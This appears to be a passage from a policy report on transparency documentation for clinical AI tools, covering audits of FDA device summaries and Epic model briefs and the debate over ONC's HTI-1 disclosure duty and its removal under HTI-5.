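General model cards have some of the same gaps. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined ten cards for models such as speech recognisers and chatbots. All ten covered the data, training or test results, but none explained how the developers would keep the model accurate.

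### The FDA's public summaries

Lin and colleagues found that 47% of the FDA's summaries did not report the study design and 82% did not report the number of sites. Only 9% included any assessment of bias. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160.

Sensitivity appeared in 24% of summaries and positive predictive value in 6%. These two figures exaggerate the problem, because the FDA's list includes whole scanners that contain some AI, and a scanner that doesn't diagnose anything has no sensitivity to report. Leaving out sample size or study design is harder to excuse. The 1,227 summaries analysed in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) averaged 11 pages, so lack of space is not much of an explanation for the omissions.

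### Missing, or only missing from public view?

A gap in a public document may mean that the company never did the test, showed the results only to a regulator, or published them where the auditors did not look. The Epic audit is the least affected by this problem because its reviewers read what customers receive. If a brief had no subgroup results, a hospital could not have learned them from it, even if Epic had them.

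The other two audits cover only public information. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may leave out evidence that the FDA saw. They also checked the devices' instructions for use and found nothing relevant to their analysis, so users may not get some of the missing information either. Even less was public in Europe. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* pointed out in 2021 that no public database there held the clinical validation behind a product's certificate.

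Companies may know much more about their tools than they publish. In an earlier study, *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness with Three Medical AI Tools*, Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) asked developers to complete a longer version of the survey themselves and then questioned them in a call. The three tools scored 59%, 67% and 67%, at least twice the median for public information in the later audit. The comparison is rough because the developers were volunteers and two of the tools were not yet on sale. Even in this setting, business secrecy was a major obstacle to full answers.

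The difference between missing and undisclosed evidence matters most for claims that nobody has tested a device. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or disability.

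The title overstates what the method can show. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed any trial that a summary didn't mention. They report that 12 of 1,357 devices had peer-reviewed publications, but they counted only papers from those trials. Lin and colleagues searched for any paper on a device's performance and found at least one for 272 of 691 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean that regulators were lax.

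A hospital choosing a product can't use results that haven't been disclosed, so to the hospital they may look the same as results that don't exist. A company can fix the first gap by disclosing the results, but the second requires somebody to run a study.

From January 2025, US rules required suppliers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 source attributes for each predictive tool they supplied with it. No published audit appears to have checked what they disclosed.

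### Are newer documents better?

After reading a draft of the Stanford paper, Epic added confidence intervals, its method of handling missing data, and more detail about the algorithms to its briefs. Nobody seems to have scored the briefs again or repeated the European audit.

There is more evidence about FDA devices. Lin and colleagues compared those cleared before 2021 with those cleared from 2021 to July 2023:

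| Share of devices with | Before 2021 | 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Efficacy results | 23.8% | 35.8% |
| Test data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Papers about the newest devices may not have been published yet, which could explain the fall in the last row. The drop in safety reporting is more worrying, because a company can include safety results in the summary from the start.

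Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Patients' race or ethnicity was given in 15.5% of the device summaries, compared with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices from 1995 to 2023. Sensitivity was reported in 32%, compared with the 24% that Lin and colleagues found. Different teams extracted the figures, so small differences are weak evidence of change. The rise in reporting of race and ethnicity is probably real, although most summaries still omitted it.

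All 168 devices predate the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which asks for results by subgroup. An audit of summaries from 2025 and 2026 would show whether companies have responded to it.

### Is completeness the right measure?

A complete document can still mislead. Epic's briefs for its deterioration model (which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on a ward) and the first version of its sepsis model both scored 63% against TRIPOD, and both earned credit for reporting an AUC. Patel and colleagues compared the AUCs in Epic's documents with the combined results of independent tests up to August 2025:

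| Model | AUC in Epic's documents | Average AUC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission, version 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments, version 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

A hospital could have relied on Epic's figure for deterioration much more safely than on its figure for sepsis, but the completeness score didn't reflect this difference. Epic's figures may still be accurate for the hospitals where Epic measured them. Two of the three tests of the model for death covered only cancer patients, and the third, in people aged 65 and over, gave an AUC of 0.82.

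A complete document may also be hard to use, as the Dutch clinicians found with the technical wording of the TRIPOD checklist. Mingels and colleagues add that such standards cover the model but not the software around it. A brief could satisfy every TRIPOD item without showing nurses where the alert appears in the patient's record. A ward manager could find a four-sentence note on alerts per 1,000 visits more useful, even though it would satisfy very few of the items.

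A total score also gives a vital warning the same weight as a minor detail. Vara, a breast-screening tool, had the highest score in the European audit, at 61%. Its public documents lacked a warning that nobody had tested it outside Germany, which a hospital in France would need to know. SenseCare Chest scored 8%, but it was the only product with any warning in the EU database. The warning was that users should not rely on it alone for a diagnosis.

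Scoring rules can fail to reward honesty. In the 2022 pilot, a developer who admitted that a test had not taken place scored zero on that question, the same as one who refused to answer. The admission is far more useful to a hospital, which then knows it must arrange the test itself.

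## Should the law make software developers disclose documentation to hospitals?

A supplier that has never tested its model outside the hospitals that provided its training data has little reason to say so. Since January 2025, US rules have required some suppliers to either describe such a test or tell customers they have nothing to report. In October 2026, the government finalised rules that end this requirement on 28 December. It was still in force as of early December.

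Both sets of rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). ONC runs the programme that certifies health-record software. The programme is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a letter to HHS, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites ONC's finding that nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals use certified software.

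### The 31 source attributes

The Federal Register (2024) carries the full text of the first rule, known as HTI-1 (short for "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability"). It covers tools that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A tool doesn't have to be a medical device to meet this definition. For each one supplied with certified software, the supplier had to describe 31 source attributes:

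| Group | Number | What the supplier had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer and contact; who funded development; what the output is; what type of output it is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; whether the tool informs, supports or replaces a clinician's decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations that call for caution; known risks and limits |
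| Development and inputs | 4 | Rules for including and excluding patients; use of inputs such as race, sex, age and social circumstances; how representative the training data were; how relevant they are to the intended setting |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developers tried to make the output fair; how they managed bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place; who ran it; which patients it covered; how it worked |
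| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness in outside data; studies of the tool's effect on outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often someone monitors validity; the same for fairness; validity and fairness in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the tool changes; how often the supplier corrects problems with validity or fairness |

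For 11 of these, the supplier could answer that no information was available. The 11 cover external validation, results in outside data, studies of outcomes, results in local data, and updates. HTI-1 therefore didn't require anyone to test a tool on outside data. Suppliers did have to report validity and fairness in data from the same source as the training data, so a supplier without those results would have had to produce them. A hospital that found "not available" beside external validation would know that it had to look elsewhere for evidence or do the test itself.

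Suppliers could also choose their own performance measures. A supplier could report an AUC as evidence of validity and omit the share of false alerts at the threshold a hospital would use. A committee could then receive all 31 items and still be unable to work out how many patients its nurses would have to check.

Descriptions had to be in plain language. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, the software could display them directly, show them after a further click, or link to them. The certification criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lets "a limited set of identified users" activate a tool. HTI-1 used the same phrase for the people who could look up the tool's attributes, so it did not require access for every nurse. The phrase fits a hospital's software administrators and safety staff at least as well as the doctors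 on a ward.

The second duty concerned how suppliers manage risk. *Unveiling Progress*, by Drummond Group, a company that tests and certifies health software, divides risk management into risk analysis, risk mitigation and governance. The analysis had to consider a tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Suppliers had to publish a summary of their risk management, but they had to show the 31 attributes only to the software's users.

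### Which tools the duty covered

No supplier had to offer predictive tools in the first place. If a hospital did use one, the duty depended on how the tool had reached it. In guidance also titled *Decision support interventions*, ONC counts a tool as part of the certified software if the supplier explicitly offered customers the capability to use it, whoever built it. For the imaginary hospital that wants a readmission model, this would mean:

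| Where the model comes from | Who has to provide the attributes |
|---|---|
| The record-software supplier built it | That supplier |
| Another company built it, and the record-software supplier offers it to customers | The record-software supplier |
| The hospital bought it directly from another company | Nobody; the record software only needs fields in which staff can enter the attributes |
| The hospital built it | Nobody; as above |

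The third row is a large gap. In the survey by Richwine and colleagues, most hospitals with predictive models had some from their record-software supplier, but about two-thirds had some from other outside developers. The survey doesn't show what share of models the duty covered, because it counted hospitals rather than models and some of the other developers' models may have come through the record software. Many hospitals probably used some models that the duty covered and some that it didn't.

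### What ONC is removing, and why

ONC proposed removing both duties on 29 December 2025, less than a year after they began, and took comments until 27 February (Federal Register, 2025). It released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 and published it officially two days later. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter from the US Government Accountability Office to Congress. Nonalgorithmic, a blog on AI in health care, gives the December date for the removal of both the attributes and the risk-management duty. Suppliers can still disclose the same facts voluntarily after that.

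In the proposal, ONC gave four reasons, which the California Department of Justice lists before disputing them:

1. Most clinical users lack the time or technical background for the attributes, and there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed one.
2. No published research showed that disclosure had improved how health organisations evaluate and use AI.
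3. Other technology companies sold similar AI without the same duty, which the developers of certified software called "unacceptable".
4. A lighter burden would encourage innovation.

ONC justified the final rule with much the same arguments. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, adds that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost. The stated aim of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is to make it easier for developers to enter the market so that hospitals have more products to choose from.

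A large majority of commenters opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic. People who write to a regulator are seldom typical of everyone the rule affects, so their arguments matter more than their number. The two sides disagree mainly about who reads the attributes, what disclosure costs, whether other regulators have overlapping rules, and whether hospitals could get the information without a law.

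### Did anyone read the attributes?

ONC is probably right about clinicians. Lack of time was a common complaint in the Dutch interviews by Mingels and colleagues, and there is no obvious reason to expect American doctors to have more time.

Opponents reply that clinicians were never the main readers. Some commenters pointed instead to the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and look after safety. The Dutch interviews support this, since most of the clinicians left assessing models to others.

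But ONC's claim covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses. To rebut it, opponents need evidence that hospital committees used the attributes, and they have little. The California Department of Justice reports that providers told its investigators that getting understandable information from suppliers was important. It also cites a March 2025 survey in which about 90% of more than 150 members of CHAI, the coalition behind the Applied Model Card, rated transparency in AI as important. CHAI's members are unusually interested in the subject, and saying that information is important doesn't show that people use it.

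The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who signed the letter, also reports that CHAI deployed its card in 36 health systems. This is closer to evidence of use, but he doesn't say how many cards suppliers completed or whether any changed a decision. He says the deployment came after the March survey, later in 2025, but cites a CHAI post dated 3 March, so the figure may describe the start of a trial.

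ONC's evidence is no better, since it is only a lack of published evidence after less than a year, and hospital committees rarely report what they have read. Duke's current Model Facts template includes the items on the list, which is a small sign that people on the hospital side found them useful.

The number of readers is also a poor measure of the benefit. If one committee member noticed that the developers had excluded nursing home residents, the hospital might change how it used the model for thousands of people. ONC's second reason, the lack of research on whether disclosure improves decisions, is more relevant. The benefit is unproven, but nobody has yet done a study that could have detected one.

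### What did the duty cost?

HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. That estimate covers the whole rule, of which the source attributes are only one part. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others.

The figure also covers an unlimited period. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the annual saving as $108.1 million from 2027 onwards. HHS converts this to a single sum by discounting future savings at 7% a year ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 is about $1.54 billion).

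ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) had earlier estimated that the original proposal, which would have removed 34 criteria instead of 14, would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year. The average saving was 4,000 hours for each developer, which implies about 350 developers.

Neither estimate covers the attributes alone, but the FactSheets study allows a rough guess. Staff in that study spent 33 to 39 hours on each finished FactSheet, not counting readers' time. At 40 hours per tool, a supplier with 20 predictive tools would need 800 hours to describe them all, a fifth of the average saving that ONC expected from its proposal. The work could take much longer, because a FactSheet for colleagues needs no legal review and the supplier would also have had to adapt its software and keep the descriptions up to date.

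Gayed argues that suppliers were paying engineers to build a screen that nobody read. Gayed writes for investors and, in the same article, offers Oracle, which supplies health-record software, as a stock idea. Gayed's description also makes the duty sound harder to meet than it was, since a supplier could link to a document instead of building a detailed screen for clinicians.

Some of the work that suppliers avoid will fall to hospitals. Suppose a supplier takes 20 hours to answer one hospital's own questionnaire. A standard document that takes 40 hours to write would make up for that time once it had replaced two questionnaires, and it would save the hospitals time as well. In practice, a standard document can replace only the common questions, so the supplier would need more than two customers to recover the 40 hours. If hardly any hospitals would have asked, the document would take more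 time than it saved. How much work disclosure adds therefore depends partly on how many hospitals want the information, which the two sides dispute.

Nobody in the dispute seems to have measured how mandatory disclosure affects innovation. ONC argues that the burden discouraged investment, while the California Department of Justice argues that hospitals will adopt AI more readily if they have reason to trust it. Both effects are plausible and could occur together.

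The developers' complaint about unequal treatment is easier to check. Two companies could sell a hospital the same kind of sepsis model, and only the one that also supplied the hospital's record software would have to disclose the attributes. California answers that certification still sets an example for the whole industry, and that ONC should not adopt the lowest common standard. Unequal treatment could equally justify extending the duty to other developers or ending it, but ONC can use certification to reach only the companies that want to be in its programme.

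The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, welcomed HTI-5 on the day of its release. It was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and had dropped or postponed some proposals that worried it. Its statement doesn't mention source attributes, so it is weak evidence of how much developers minded the duty to disclose them.

### Do other regulators cover the same ground?

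The FDA reviews only software that counts as a medical device, and much decision-support software is exempt. The FDA's January 2026 guidance probably exempted more of it. For exempt tools, ONC's list was the closest thing to a federal documentation requirement.

Device regulators would probably not review a model that predicts missed appointments. The California Department of Justice describes one that the University of California San Francisco examined, which helped staff decide which appointments to double-book. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others, so they were more likely to find that someone else had their slot. HTI-1's definition was broad enough to include a tool like this if a supplier offered it with certified software. The supplier would then have had to describe the tool's intended use, report its fairness in data from the same source as the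 training data, and either report its fairness in outside data or state that it had no such results.

The federal rule against discrimination, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, places the duty on health-care providers rather than software suppliers. Providers have to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, but a hospital may have no way of seeing the inputs. Under one of the 31 attributes, the supplier had to disclose them.

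The two rules therefore complemented each other, although their subjects overlapped. Once HTI-5 takes effect, the hospital will still have to look for these inputs, but its supplier will no longer have to list them. State law can also hold a hospital responsible for how it uses a model without requiring the supplier to disclose the inputs. California warned in 2025 that providers may break its laws if they double-book patients because a model predicts that people like them will miss appointments. A supplier may still choose to answer questions about inputs if the hospital could otherwise meet its legal duties by buying from someone else.

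### Can a hospital get the facts by asking?

Larger hospitals can put the 31 attributes in their purchasing contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends this, with new information after every update. The most important question in the dispute is whether a small hospital could do the same, and ONC's answer to a similar question favours its opponents.

The original proposal would also have removed all 13 criteria for privacy and security. Providers objected that they would have to verify these features themselves, and small and rural providers feared they lacked the bargaining power to get the features written into a contract. ONC kept the criteria. Gayed defends treating AI documentation differently, arguing that buyers can't easily check security, whereas a supplier's explanation of its own AI is a design choice that the market can judge.

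The defence doesn't hold for most of the list. Here is what the imaginary hospital could find out about its readmission model with no help from the supplier beyond the scores:

| Fact | Could the hospital find out? |
|---|---|
| How many readmissions it misses here | Yes, if someone has the time and skill to test it |
| Whether it performs worse for some of the hospital's patients | Yes, given enough cases |
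| Which facts about a patient it uses | Seldom with certainty |
| Which patients the developers excluded | No, unless they have published a paper |
| Who paid for its development | As above |
| How often the supplier will update it | No |

The first two rows are also where small hospitals have most trouble. Independent hospitals test their models much less often than hospitals in larger systems, so the hospitals least able to test a model probably need the supplier's description most.

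Before HTI-1, Epic gave its customers documents about its models without a federal rule on AI documentation, so developers could still disclose some information if the duty ended. But the Stanford reviewers found large gaps in Epic's documents, and most of the documents did not describe an external validation. Epic filled some of the gaps after reading a draft of the reviewers' paper, which suggests that outside criticism, as well as law, can improve documentation.

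In August 2022 the California Department of Justice began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and said that suppliers treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, doesn't say how many hospitals answered. The inquiry began more than two years before HTI-1 required suppliers to disclose anything, so it is better evidence that hospitals had trouble getting information than that the rule solved the problem.

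In its comments on HTI-5, NRHA, an association for rural health care with more than 21,000 members, told ONC that it had supported HTI-1 partly because the rule improved the transparency of algorithms. The Minnesota Department of Health warned in its comments that providers might be unable to evaluate AI tools properly without facts such as who was in the training data.

Pressure from large health systems may make a disclosure law less necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that small hospitals will see the documentation. If a few large systems insist on full documentation, the supplier has to write it. Giving a copy to a small hospital then costs almost nothing, and the supplier might do so to win the sale. But it could also keep the document confidential, and would have a reason to if the results were unflattering. Laws against deception help only in part. In 2024, Texas settled with a health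 AI company over what the California Department of Justice calls false claims about its products, but a supplier that says nothing about external validation has made no false claim about it.

### Could ONC have changed the duty instead?

Bonta argued that if providers found the attributes hard to use, ONC should have revised them. HTI-1 had at least three faults that a revision could have addressed.

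The attributes appeared inside the software, so a hospital that already had it could read them before switching on a new tool, but a hospital still choosing between two suppliers might have no access to either set. If suppliers had to publish the attributes, as they had to publish summaries of their risk management, hospitals could compare products before buying. Researchers could also check the attributes on behalf of hospitals that lack the staff. Suppliers would probably resist publication, although most of the attributes reveal much less than a model's code would.

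The law could also change what developers have to disclose. A shorter list could leave out general accounts of their approach to fairness and require results for each patient group, with the number of cases. It could also require the number of true alerts, false alerts and missed cases per 1,000 patients at a stated threshold. Some suppliers would have to do more testing, so a shorter list might not reduce the total cost.

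Scope is the hardest fault to repair, because ONC would need some other legal power to cover companies outside its programme. HHS could instead require hospitals, as a condition of taking part in Medicare, to keep documentation for every predictive tool they use. This would treat all suppliers alike, but the penalty for missing documents would fall on the hospital. A small hospital might have to give up a useful tool because its supplier refused to provide them.

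Long-term care providers have suggested a more modest approach. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026) asked ONC to write model contract language that providers could use to demand what certification would no longer guarantee. The same approach would work for the 31 attributes. It would cost suppliers nothing unless a customer used it, and hospitals would not each have to pay a lawyer to draft the same terms. However, it would do little for a hospital whose supplier can refuse to sign.
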